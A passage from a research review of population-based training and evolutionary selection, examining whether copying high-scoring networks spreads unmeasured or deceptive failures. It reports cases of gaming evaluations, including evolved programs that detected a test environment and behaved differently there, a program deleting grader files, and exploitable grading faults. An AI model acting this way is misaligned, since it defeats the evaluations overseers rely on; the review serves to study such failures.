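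Questions that each involve related beliefs made little difference on their own, with a final score of 0.712, but the score reached 0.992 when they were combined with mutation. Eicher suggests that beliefs with low signals hitchhike on related ones with high signals. This is plausible, but a higher test score isn't enough to show it. Testing it would require tracking individual beliefs and comparing runs with and without the links between them.

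### Changing the test during the run

Level 4 compares six modified scenarios with an unmodified baseline. In one, the program periodically adds questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that have become common. Adding them lowered the average true value by 0.060 (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons) but did not significantly change the test score. Eicher suggests that the new questions may disrupt the population until it adapts.

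The scoring formula is another possible explanation. A deceptive belief has a positive signal by definition, so each new question that touches it adds to its carrier's score. This assumes that the code follows the published formula and that the evaluators don't also start marking the answers differently.

Another scenario improves the evaluators by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. The deceptive share fell by 0.044 (p = 0.008), but the test score also fell, by 0.101. The true value rose by 0.048, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.059). Part of the fall in the deceptive share may be relabelling. Once evaluators mark down a harmful belief, it no longer counts as deceptive, even if every member still has it. The true value is the better measure because relabelling can't affect it.

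Only the scenario that combined changing questions, improving evaluators and mutation raised true value and reduced the deceptive share without lowering the test score. Compared with the baseline, true value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 0.087 (both p < 0.001), while the test score did not change significantly. Eicher argues that mutation supplies the variation and the better evaluators direct selection towards the right trait. The claim about mutation is convincing, because exact copying soon leaves almost no variation for a corrected test to select from.

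The contribution of the changing questions is much less clear. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so mutation and better evaluators might have been enough. The combined scenario also used stronger versions of the changes than the separate tests did. According to the write-up, it updated its questions every 12 rounds instead of 15 and its evaluators every 18 instead of 20, and its target for the final correlation was 0.95 instead of 0.9. The improvement was also modest. By the write-up's cluster weights, about 42% of the beliefs in the pool are deceptive at the start, so a reduction of about nine percentage points leaves most of them in place.

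### Differences from population-based training

Eicher's model selects with a softmax instead of PBT's truncation selection. With a softmax, the size of the difference between two scores affects selection, and any member can disappear in any round. When scores carry no information, replacing the whole population each round makes drift about 1.7 times as fast as replacing a fifth of a population of the same size.

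A bigger difference is that Eicher's members don't learn. Between rounds they change only by random swaps, so the simulation can't show whether gradient descent would weaken an inherited failure or teach it to members that never copied it. Beliefs are also separate items whose effects on the score combine, and removing one doesn't change the others. Eicher acknowledges this and proposes networks of interacting beliefs as an extension. The work has a single author, though the code is public. The simulation is good evidence for what selection on a flawed score does to traits that copies inherit exactly, but not for how large the effect would be in trained networks.

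### Failures that evolved in practice

Researchers in digital evolution breed computer programs or simulated creatures by copying, mutating and selecting them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes from this work, which the organisers selected from 90 submissions. Such a collection can show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often. It probably overrepresents failures that raise the score compared with those that leave it unchanged, because a suspiciously high score prompts researchers to check what the program is doing.

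In a typical score-raising case from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop the self-copying programs he was studying from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. These mutants passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Evading the test led to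 more copies, so this failure in effect raised their score, and it spread by inheritance.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of not performing them during its single test at birth, and so of passing. The survivors could then outbreed their rivals. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

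Selection similar to PBT's can also favor an unreliable failure. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of one network, scored each on a single episode of play, and built the next network from a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, one of three training runs produced a network that exploited a bug that makes the platforms blink and awards points until time runs out. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of around 24,000.

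When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the final network 30 times from different starting conditions, it failed to trigger the bug in 22 of them. That didn't prevent the exploit from being selected. If about a quarter of 798 similar copies trigger the bug in a given round, that is about 200 copies, more than enough to fill all 50 top places. The failure is score-raising, and a low success rate protects a population from it only if the successes are too rare to fill the top group. (Because the program averages the winners instead of copying them individually, this experiment can't show a failure spreading from one lineage to others.)

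GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scored programs by how closely their output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that program and all its peers. Because the deletion raised every program's score, the program responsible gained no advantage over the others. While the files were missing, no other fault in the population affected the scores either. A sudden rise in scores across a population can therefore look like inheritance even when it comes from damage to the shared evaluation and the program responsible was never copied.

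Early experiments in evolving programs also produced a failure that did not affect a program's score in any single round. The programs kept growing until the process became very slow, and most of the growth was junk code that researchers could delete without changing what the programs did. As in survival of the flattest, the junk spread because it made offspring less likely to be harmed by random changes. The extra code used computing time, which the score did not count.

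Traits that lower the score can also persist if no mutation can remove them. In experiments by Peter Krcah, a simulated swimming creature had a small fin with no obvious use. The fin was what remained of a large block that an early ancestor had acquired, which later interfered with swimming. Mutation in this system could not delete a body part, so selection shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

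In a simulator called Aevol, researchers bred organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations quickly lost the secretion genes, but some kept them in every repeat of the experiment from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually also damaged something the organism needed. Secretion was a cooperative trait, but a harmful behaviour could persist in the same way if it shared weights with a skill that the score rewards. Gradient descent might separate the two more easily than random mutation does, but only if doing so increases the training reward.

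## Lineage records and persistent behaviours in trained populations

A PBT program can log which member copied which, which gives a family tree of the population. Jaderberg and colleagues published two such trees in 2017, one for image generators and one for agents that played Atari games. In both, all the final members descended from a single initial member.

### One founder

As selection theory predicts, the copying rule eventually leaves only one founder's descendants, even if the scores are random. The 45 image generators had up to 200 rounds in which to copy, and random ranking would take about 150 on average to produce a common ancestor in a population that size, so the image tree is little evidence that the winning founder was better than the rest. The Atari tree is somewhat stronger evidence, because the largest Atari populations had 80 members and at most 250 rounds, while random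 ranking would take about 265 on average.

A control group in which scores don't decide who gets copied would separate the two explanations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a neutral control, for language-model agents that inherit mutated prompts. None of its ten neutral runs ended with a single founder's descendants, and the largest founding line made up 32% of the final population on average. When selection was based on token use, the amount of text a model processes, one founder's line took over in eight of ten runs and the largest line averaged 93%. When selection was based on accuracy, the largest line averaged only 47%. How far a hitchhiking trait can spread therefore seems to depend heavily on the metric.

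For an unmeasured failure, the latest common ancestor of the final members matters more than the founder. The image generators started with random weights, so their founder had no learned behaviour to pass on, but the latest common ancestor may have existed much later in the run. If that ancestor had already learned a bad habit, every final member's line received it through copying, whereas a habit that one of its descendants learned afterwards was copied to only part of the population. In either case, the final members may have lost the habit, because gradient descent kept changing the weights after each copy.

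The 2017 trees can't show whether selection spread unmeasured failures, because the only information they record about each network's behaviour is its score. They show that large sub-populations lasted a long time before one took over. During that period, an engineer who found a failure in one lineage could have searched another for a network without it.

That period may be short in newer systems. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) evolves language-model agents on a task set called Polyglot, and in all three of its runs the lineage that produced the best agents was established by the second generation. In two runs, one first-generation agent was the parent of almost every later agent. Xu and colleagues' language-model populations also had many chances to converge. The program replaced members 82 times in a population of 8 and 180 times in a population of 16, so each place was refilled ten or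 eleven times on average.

### Luck and damage after copying

Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that when an agent happened to explore well in the 3D levels of DeepMind Lab, copying quickly spread its weights to more workers. They present this as a benefit, since one agent's discovery helps all the others, but they don't report whether any bad behaviours spread along with the discovery.

In the lineage trees, almost every image generator scored better than its parent, but some Atari agents' scores fell sharply after copying and perturbation, even late in the run. A copy starts with its source's weights, so the drop probably came from training under the new settings, although noise in the ten-episode average may explain part of it. If training can ruin a skill this quickly, it can presumably also remove an inherited failure or create a new one.

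Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that PBT is well suited to correcting such instability, because the program soon overwrites an agent whose score has collapsed. This works only when the damage lowers the agent's score.

### Copying weights without settings

The 2017 paper also tested which part of a copy produced the benefit. On four DeepMind Lab levels, agents in populations of 20 copied only settings, only weights, or both. The baseline was 20 agents trained independently with randomly chosen settings.

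| Level | No copying | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nav_maze_random_goal_01 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| lt_horse_shoe_color | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| emstm_watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| emstm_non_match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |

Copying both weights and settings did better than copying only settings on every level, by 3.6 to 43.3 points. This suggests that inherited weights still affected performance after the millions of steps between copying events. If training had completely erased the effects of ancestry, as in the limiting case that Borghi and colleagues analyse, copying the weights as well would have made no difference.

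The value of copying weights alone is less clear. It did worse than the baseline on two levels and better on the other two, including emstm_non_match, where it scored highest of the four conditions. The paper gives one number per condition with no measure of error, so some of this variation may be noise. No one measured how often a particular failure occurred in each condition, which would have shown whether it spread through the weights or the settings.

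Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, ran a cleaner version of the weights-only test. They gave 32 simulated robots identical, fixed settings, let PBT copy only weights, and compared the results with those of 32 robots trained without copying, using seven random seeds. Copying improved the best score on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two running tasks, but PBT could also fall behind independent training. The settings were fixed, so they can't explain the shortfall. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute it to a loss of diversity, since repeated copying leaves the robots too alike to find a better way of moving.

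Comparing a PBT population with a single network can be misleading. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained eight learners that took turns, so each made an eighth as many updates as a learner trained alone. The population did better than the single learner on a sequence of tasks, but the paper attributes this to the smaller number of updates per learner and concludes that selection was unnecessary. Fewer updates could also explain a difference in unmeasured behaviour. The paper also measured how differently the members behaved, which is rare in this literature. The PBT population was the least diverse of three population methods on six of eleven tasks.

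### Robots that stand still

In *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe behaviours that persisted in their populations. They trained eight simulated robots at a time and replaced the worst one at each selection round. On Hopper, which rewards a robot for staying up and moving forward, the robots often learned to stand but not to move. On Humanoid, they often learned a gait that did not use the knee. Wan and colleagues describe both as stable behaviours that use fewer movements than the robot's body allows.

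These failures raise the score at first. A robot that stands collects more reward than one that falls over, so the program copies it. Later, standing limits the score, because a robot that hops forward would earn more. But by then every member may be standing still, and ranking them can't favour hopping if none of them hop. The selection metric reflects the failure only once the population contains a better alternative.

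Standing still is easier for selection to remove than a failure that doesn't affect the score, such as arm-swinging. Once one robot learns to hop, it will score higher than the robots that stand still, and copies of it will replace them.

To reduce the problem, Wan and colleagues changed the selection interval, the amount of training between rounds, which had been one million simulation steps. For Hopper and Humanoid, they started with five million steps and gradually shortened the interval to one million, which gave new behaviours more time to improve returns early in training. Standard PBT's average return rose from 1,667 to 2,002 on Hopper and from 7,498 to 7,954 on Humanoid, but with standard errors between 222 and 666, neither gain is conclusive. PB2, a variant that chooses new settings with a statistical model, improved more clearly on Hopper, from 1,253 to 2,027. Wan and colleagues'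 method also improved on both tasks.

Wan and colleagues report that the longer early interval reduced the stuck behaviours, but they give only returns, not the number of robots that stood still. It's also unclear how much copying contributed to the problem. Random search, which involves no copying, scored just 339 on Hopper and 4,004 on Humanoid with the same network design. Many robots may have learned these behaviours independently, and PBT may have spread the best versions of them.

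There is better reason to suspect copying on HalfCheetah, because random search reached 9,502 and PBT only 8,455. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a small population copying mediocre behaviour too early and then exploring too little, which they call a well-known weakness of PBT. Their method periodically starts new networks and trains them partly to imitate one of the best old ones. It reached 13,450, although it also searched over network designs. The new networks do not inherit weights, but they could still acquire an unmeasured habit by learning to choose the same actions as the old network.

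### Early gains and later costs

A high learning rate lets a network make large changes and find better solutions, but it also makes the weights jump around any solution they find. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, so the score rises almost at once. A program that ranks networks at short intervals will therefore favour the low rate, even if the high one would have led to a better network later.

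The effect can reinforce itself because once low-rate members have replaced the high-rate ones, the population makes smaller changes and becomes less likely to find a better solution. Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse and distinguish it from diversity collapse, in which copying makes the members themselves too similar.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared PBT with the usual learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. The usual schedule keeps the learning rate high for much of training and then cuts it in steps, whereas PBT began cutting it at the start. PBT's best networks averaged 70.9% accuracy on test images, compared with 76.0% for networks that followed the usual schedule.

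Dalibard and Jaderberg then trained a new network from scratch with the sequence of settings that had produced each best PBT network. It received no copied weights and had slightly more training data, but its accuracy was still only 71.7%. The settings alone could therefore reproduce the poor result in a new network. Replaying the settings this way could also help test whether an unmeasured failure comes from settings or from inherited weights, but they used it only to measure accuracy.

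### Selecting for the rate of improvement

The proposed remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups with different selection metrics. One group runs ordinary PBT and selects for the current score. The other groups select for weights that improve quickly when trained under another group's settings.

Separate workers called evaluators measure this. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in one of these groups and the settings of the best network in the next group, then trains and records its score. The program compares evaluators over the part of training where their scores overlap. Suppose two networks both reach 60% accuracy, and after the same amount of further training one has 65% and the other 62%. The program prefers the first, even if it took longer to reach 60%. If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the network whose settings it copied, that network copies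 the evaluator's weights.

FIRE PBT relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. On ImageNet, over five runs with 50 workers, replaying the schedules it found gave 76.5% test accuracy, almost the same as the 76.6% from the hand-tuned schedule. With 22 workers it reached 76.0%. Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained simulated robots on Ant and Humanoid, with three runs per method. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher returns than PBT and random search.

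"Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training" (FIRE PBT) selects on accuracy on 10,000 images, and the only other measure it reports is accuracy on 50,000 test images, which tests the same skill on new examples. A failure unrelated to accuracy would also be unrelated to how fast accuracy improves, so FIRE PBT would be no more likely than ordinary PBT to remove it. It might even favour a robot that steadily learns to exploit a simulator bug, because the robot's score would rise quickly.

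### Selecting at several speeds

Doulazmi and colleagues proposed a remedy, MF-PBT, that keeps the ordinary score but selects on it at different intervals. They divided 32 robots into four groups of eight and ran selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. Frequent selection lets a group adapt quickly, while less frequent selection gives a robot time to recover from a temporary fall in its score.

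Robots can also move between groups. In each round, a group replaces its worst quarter with altered copies of its best quarter, as in PBT, and compares its next-worst quarter with robots from other groups. If a robot from a slower group scores higher, the faster group copies that robot's weights and settings. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the weights and combines them with the settings of its own best robot. This stops the fast groups from spreading learning rates that are too low.

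After one billion steps, typical scores over seven runs were as follows.

| Task | Random search | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Ordinary PBT, with selection every million steps, fell behind random search on every task except Hopper. On Walker2D, it reached 3,822 after 50 million steps, well ahead of random search, but gained almost nothing in the next 950 million. A short experiment would therefore have missed the problem.

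Doulazmi and colleagues also describe Humanoid robots that learned to run on one leg. This gait scores well, but small departures from it score badly, so a robot usually has to get worse before it can learn to use both legs. Frequent selection removes robots during that decline. They show one PBT run on Humanoid that collapsed in this way and stopped improving after 340 million steps. This supports the earlier observations by Wan and colleagues, although neither paper reports how many robots got stuck.

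Doulazmi and colleagues traced the best Humanoid robot's history back through every copy. Its weights had passed through groups with different selection intervals. They were in a fast group early on, then in slower groups, and finally in fast groups again. An unmeasured failure stored in those weights could have moved with them, because the rule that blocks settings from the fast groups does not block weights. The researchers measured only reward, averaged over 512 evaluation episodes, so their results don't show whether this happened.

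In one of two supplementary experiments on simpler remedies, the researchers saved the 16 best robots found so far and periodically returned them to the population. This helped on Hopper, where scores sometimes collapsed suddenly, but on Humanoid the saved robots soon all had the same kind of solution. Returning saved robots can restore a skill the population has lost, but it can't remove a habit that all of them share.

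The other experiment increased the population. Jaderberg and colleagues had found that larger populations generally did better, with diminishing returns. Doulazmi and colleagues found that increasing the population to 80 robots greatly improved PBT's results on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 robots than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds a promising but limited gait sooner and then copies it.

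### Later tests of the remedies

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* compares several of these methods on eight image and robot tasks, with populations of eight. FIRE PBT had the lowest overall score of the five older variants, probably because its groups were too small. Its good results on ImageNet may therefore not hold for small populations, since even the smallest test there used 22 workers. The comparison did not include MF-PBT, which also needs a population large enough to divide.

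The same experiments support the finding that the best interval depends on the task. The older variants did best on Humanoid when selection happened after every 10% or 33% of the training budget, and on Hopper when it happened after every 1% or 3.3%. Wan and colleagues' longest interval was about 3.3% of their budget, which may have been long enough for Hopper but too short for Humanoid.

The paper's own method selects frequently at first. Whenever progress stalls, it restarts with double the interval between selections and gives half the population completely new random weights. Removing this reinitialisation made performance moderately worse. The new networks could also help a population recover from an unmeasured failure that every member has inherited, because they start without it. But they compete on the same score against networks that keep part of their old weights, so selection may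 replace them before anyone notices the difference.

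## Measurements that selection did not use

Some PBT experiments report a second score that was not used to choose which networks to copy, and in most of these experiments that score rose. If selection had raised its metric by spreading a hidden defect that also hurt the second score, the second score should have fallen or risen less than the metric.

### Images and translations

Jaderberg and colleagues selected image generators by their Inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier is confident about each generated image and the images together cover many classes. They wanted to report the standard version of the score, which uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. To avoid optimising that version directly, they selected on one whose classifier was trained on CIFAR, a dataset of much smaller images.

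The best generator trained with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule scored 6.39 on the CIFAR version, which was the selection metric, and the best PBT generator scored 6.80, a gain of 0.41. The gain was about as large on the ImageNet version, which selection did not use, at 0.44 (from 6.45 to 6.89).

The two scores did not always agree. When the program used binary tournaments instead of truncation selection, the best generator scored only 0.03 lower on the CIFAR version but 0.15 lower on the ImageNet version. Also, under truncation selection, some generator reached 7.02 on the ImageNet version at some point in training, but the one with the best CIFAR score at the end had only 6.89. (Part of that gap is luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.)

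For translation, the program selected on BLEU for one set of news sentences, and the final test used another set from a different year. PBT raised the selection score from 23.71 to 24.23 and the test score from 22.30 to 22.65. The test gain was about two thirds of the selection gain, possibly because the population had partly adapted to the sentences used for selection. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, and the paper gives no measure of error for these figures.

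In both cases the second score is similar to the first. A generator that reproduced its training pictures would do well with either classifier. A translator that occasionally dropped the word "not" would reverse the meaning of those sentences but lose very little BLEU on either set, since BLEU counts matching words and phrases.

### Eight language models with separate test sets

Xu and colleagues compared eight PBT learners with eight independent ones. All 16 started from the same pretrained language model and trained by reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. The researchers also used a test set that was separate from the training tasks and from the validation set that guided selection.

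Xu and colleagues used four benchmarks. Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following. AppWorld, which has a normal and a "challenge" test set, requires the model to write code that operates simulated apps. Gaia2 tests the model as a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and files; for this benchmark the paper gives only curves, which show PBT ahead. The table gives test scores on the other three as percentages, averaged over the last fifth of training.

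| Test set | Independent, average of 8 | PBT, average of 8 | Independent, best on validation | PBT, best on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned settings | 75.40 | 77.59 | 78.00 | 78.12 |
| Enigmata, poor settings | 40.87 | 76.40 | 45.86 | 76.74 |
| Nemotron | 49.28 | 60.57 | 56.81 | 62.03 |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 84.73 | 78.47 | 86.90 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83 | 63.18 | 68.35 | 64.24 |

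The average gains carried over to every test set. The gain could be much smaller for someone who wants one model. On Enigmata with tuned settings, PBT raised the average by 2.2 points but improved the model with the best validation score by only 0.12, since it mainly replaced the weak learners.

With poor initial settings, including a learning rate that was too high, independent learners improved at first and then got much worse. Xu and colleagues also tested a variant that copied learners but never changed their settings, which reached 77.73 from the tuned settings and 70.07 from the poor ones. All the learners in the poor-settings run kept the same settings throughout, so copying alone accounted for about four fifths of PBT's advantage over independent training there. The program could keep replacing damaged learners with ones that were still performing well. This is good evidence that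 copying trained weights can strongly affect the final models.

The AppWorld challenge set is the exception to the favorable results. The PBT member with the highest validation score got 64.24 on it, about four points less than the 68.35 of the best independent learner by validation score. It also did worse than the PBT member with the lowest validation score, which got 67.15. On the normal test set, the ranking of the PBT members matched validation, with 86.90 for the highest and 80.44 for the lowest.

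This result may be partly due to chance. The validation set had only 55 tasks, which each learner attempted twice per evaluation. At a success rate of 80%, a score from 110 independent attempts has a standard error of nearly four points. Averaging several evaluations reduces the noise from individual attempts but not the error from having so few tasks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the learner that scores best on one test will also score best on a harder one.

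Xu and colleagues also tracked answer length and entropy, which selection did not use, in a population of 16 on Enigmata. Answer length fell quickly and then levelled off. After that, accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so a model with low entropy gives less varied answers. Less variety hardly matters for a puzzle with one solution, but it could be a failure in a model that people also use to generate ideas. The paper doesn't report the same measurements for independent learners, so copying may have had nothing to do with the change.

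### Changing the evaluation temperature

PBT had an advantage on Enigmata and Nemotron because it could tune the temperature used for evaluation. During training, every learner generated answers at a temperature of 1. The evaluation temperature started at 0.6, and PBT could change it to anything between 0.05 and 0.75, while the independent learners kept 0.6. Validation and test scores used each member's current temperature, so a PBT member could move up the ranking by giving more predictable answers, even if its weights were no better.

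In the Enigmata run with poor settings, the evaluation temperature started at 0.1 and the population's median ended at 0.057, close to the lower limit. This is consistent with selection favouring a low temperature, although one run can't rule out drift.

To find out how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the Nemotron experiment with the temperature fixed at 0.6. The average test score was 58.60, compared with 60.57 in the original run and 59.76 in a repeat that changed only the random seed. Independent training had reached 49.28, so at least four fifths of the gain remained with the temperature fixed.

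On AppWorld, the rerun held the temperature and maximum message length fixed. It averaged 82.77 on the normal test set and 60.33 on the challenge set. The rerun kept about three quarters of PBT's original gain on the normal set but only a little over half on the challenge set. The reruns trained new populations, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Retesting the original networks at a common temperature would have been more direct.

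A mutable temperature can also hide a failure. Suppose a model insults the user in one answer out of 200 at a temperature of 0.6 but almost never at 0.06. If selection lowers the temperature because that improves accuracy, the insults disappear from the evaluations, but the weights would still produce them for anyone who later runs the model at 0.6.

### Waymo's pedestrian detector

Chen (2019), in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, describes how Waymo, a self-driving car company, worked with DeepMind to apply PBT to a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The goal was to keep recall, the share of the pedestrians in a scene that the network finds, above 99% while reducing false detections. PBT therefore selected for precision, the share of the network's detections that really are pedestrians, at high recall.

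Waymo's networks competed every 15 minutes. Each competition favors networks that happen to suit its scenes, so repeated selection can overfit to those scenes even if gradient descent never uses them. Waymo therefore kept separate sets of examples for training, the competitions and the final check.

To counter PBT's bias towards early gains, the engineers divided the population into "niches", whose members competed only with each other. They also used "fitness sharing", which gives networks an advantage for being different from the rest.

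The resulting networks produced 24% fewer false detections than a hand-tuned equivalent, while recall stayed high. Chen does not break recall down by type of pedestrian or by situation. A network with 99% recall can still miss one pedestrian in 100. If wheelchair users made up one in 200 of the pedestrians in the data, a network could miss all of them and still meet the target. Checking the same overall recall on a third set with the same mix of people would not expose the problem. (Waymo's cars also use other networks and methods to detect people, so a failure in this network would not necessarily cause an accident.)

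Niches should limit how far such a failure spreads. If the program never copies a network from one niche to another, copying can't carry a failure between them. Fitness sharing would help preserve a network that lacks a common failure, but it would equally reward a network for having an unusual one.

### Faults in the grader

A separate test set protects only against the population adapting to the individual examples used for selection. A fault in the grader usually affects both sets, so the separate set doesn't protect against it.

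Xu and colleagues used the same type of grader for training, validation and testing. Before their main Enigmata experiments, they found and corrected many faults in it. In two arithmetic games, the original grader accepted operators that the rules forbade, so a model could cheat. In a sliding-tile puzzle, an error in the program that generated the boards left 3,070 of 6,024 without a solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks.

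If these faults had remained, cheating would have been a failure that raised scores. Gradient descent would have reinforced it in each learner, and selection would have copied the learners that cheated most. Their test scores would have risen along with their validation scores, which would have looked like evidence that the population had learned to solve puzzles.

The Gaia2 experiments raise a similar concern because a language model judged parts of each answer, such as its content, plausibility and tone, by the same procedure in training and evaluation. If a learner found a phrasing that the judge tended to accept regardless of content, testing on held-out scenarios would not reveal it. This is less likely because an answer also had to make the right tool calls and pass fixed checks.

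### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even with a perfect grader, a test score may be a poor guide to how a network behaves in other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks with equally good test scores. They compared such networks using stress tests, which check behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover.

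One experiment used 50 image classifiers with the same design and training procedure but different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary ImageNet test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ordinary test accuracy was only weakly related to performance on stress tests such as this one, so the classifier with the best ordinary score did not reliably do well on them.

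Suppose a PBT program had selected among these 50 classifiers by ordinary accuracy until one line took over. For pixelated images, the winner would be close to a random draw. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one run in six would end with a founder more than 2.4 points below average. By contrast, an engineer who kept all 50 and tested them on pixelated images could pick one that was about 5.4 points above average. (These are original calculations, and they leave out any changes from further training.)

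A shared starting point doesn't remove this variation. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 classifiers from a single pretrained network, which is closer to how Xu and colleagues start a population. These averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. So fine-tuning can add failures that differ between members even when every member inherits the same failures from the pretrained model.

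D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures that vary between equally good networks from failures that all those networks share. Selection can act only on failures that vary, so the relative size of the two groups matters a lot. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* allows a rough estimate of that relative size for one task.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned with five different seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 85.05% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about half a point. On average, two of the models gave the same answer to 94.78% of the questions and were both correct on 82.44%, which leaves about 12.3% on which both were wrong. Each model was wrong on about 15% of the questions, so roughly five sixths of its errors also appeared in another model. Choosing a different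 model would not fix those shared errors. But on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the same calculation suggests that about a third of a model's errors were absent from another model.

### A speech model with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a more extreme case in a model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, starting from the same weights each time. On held-out audiobooks, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a dataset outside the training domain, they differed by up to 8.57 points.

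The model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. If PBT had ranked these six models by audiobook accuracy, it would have favored copying that model. But with six models, this would happen one time in six even if the two error rates were unrelated, so it isn't good evidence that accuracy on audiobooks makes a model worse on other speech.

The models also differed in accuracy for particular groups. On the Fair-Speech dataset, all versions of the model did worst on Black speakers, and the error rate for this group varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. To compare the effect of the seed with that of a design decision, Ginjala and colleagues trained models with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for only 8.3%. For gender and age gaps, compression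 mattered far more than the seed.

Training longer on the same recordings did not make the models more alike. The ethnicity gap varied 20% more between seeds after three passes through the data than after one. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings helped. Seeds caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours, but in only six with 960 hours. This suggests that gradient descent is more likely to remove an unmeasured difference if the training data contains something relevant to it, and that training longer on the same data is not a substitute.

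### Runs that behaved alike

Random variation can affect the score more than it affects unmeasured behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with three seeds. Accuracy varied so much between seeds that it invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already drafted. But all three versions wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Selecting one of these models by accuracy would mostly reward luck and have almost no effect on the language of the reasoning.

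Pretraining can also be fairly consistent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training generally followed a very similar course across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

The size of the hidden variation therefore has to be measured separately for each behaviour. The speech model's error rate on audiobooks would have given false reassurance about every other kind of speech, whereas a single run of the Greek model would have been enough to judge the language of its reasoning.

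### Why more members do not mean more evidence

Standard errors based on the members of a PBT population can be misleading because the members may not be independent. If eight members descend from one recent ancestor and all have a failure, or all lack it, they may provide little more than one piece of evidence about the training procedure, whereas eight independent learners would provide eight.

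Suppose a stress-test score varies between separate populations with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as accuracy on pixelated images did between the image classifiers. Estimating its average under PBT with a standard error of half a point would take about 23 populations. Xu and colleagues budgeted 2,112 GPU-hours for one population of eight on Enigmata, so 23 such populations would take almost 49,000 GPU-hours.

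Loss of variety would be easier to detect, because it appears within a single population. Xu and colleagues observed it for accuracy when they repeated the Nemotron experiment with a larger model. The independent learners' test scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the PBT members. Running a stress test unrelated to accuracy on the same 16 models would show whether behaviour that selection didn't measure had become equally uniform, but the paper doesn't report one.

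## Known behaviours tracked through copying and further training

A PBT copy starts with its source's failures. To test directly how further training changes them, researchers could plant a known failure in one member of a population, keep it out of the selection metric and follow it through copying and training. No published paper appears to report such an experiment.

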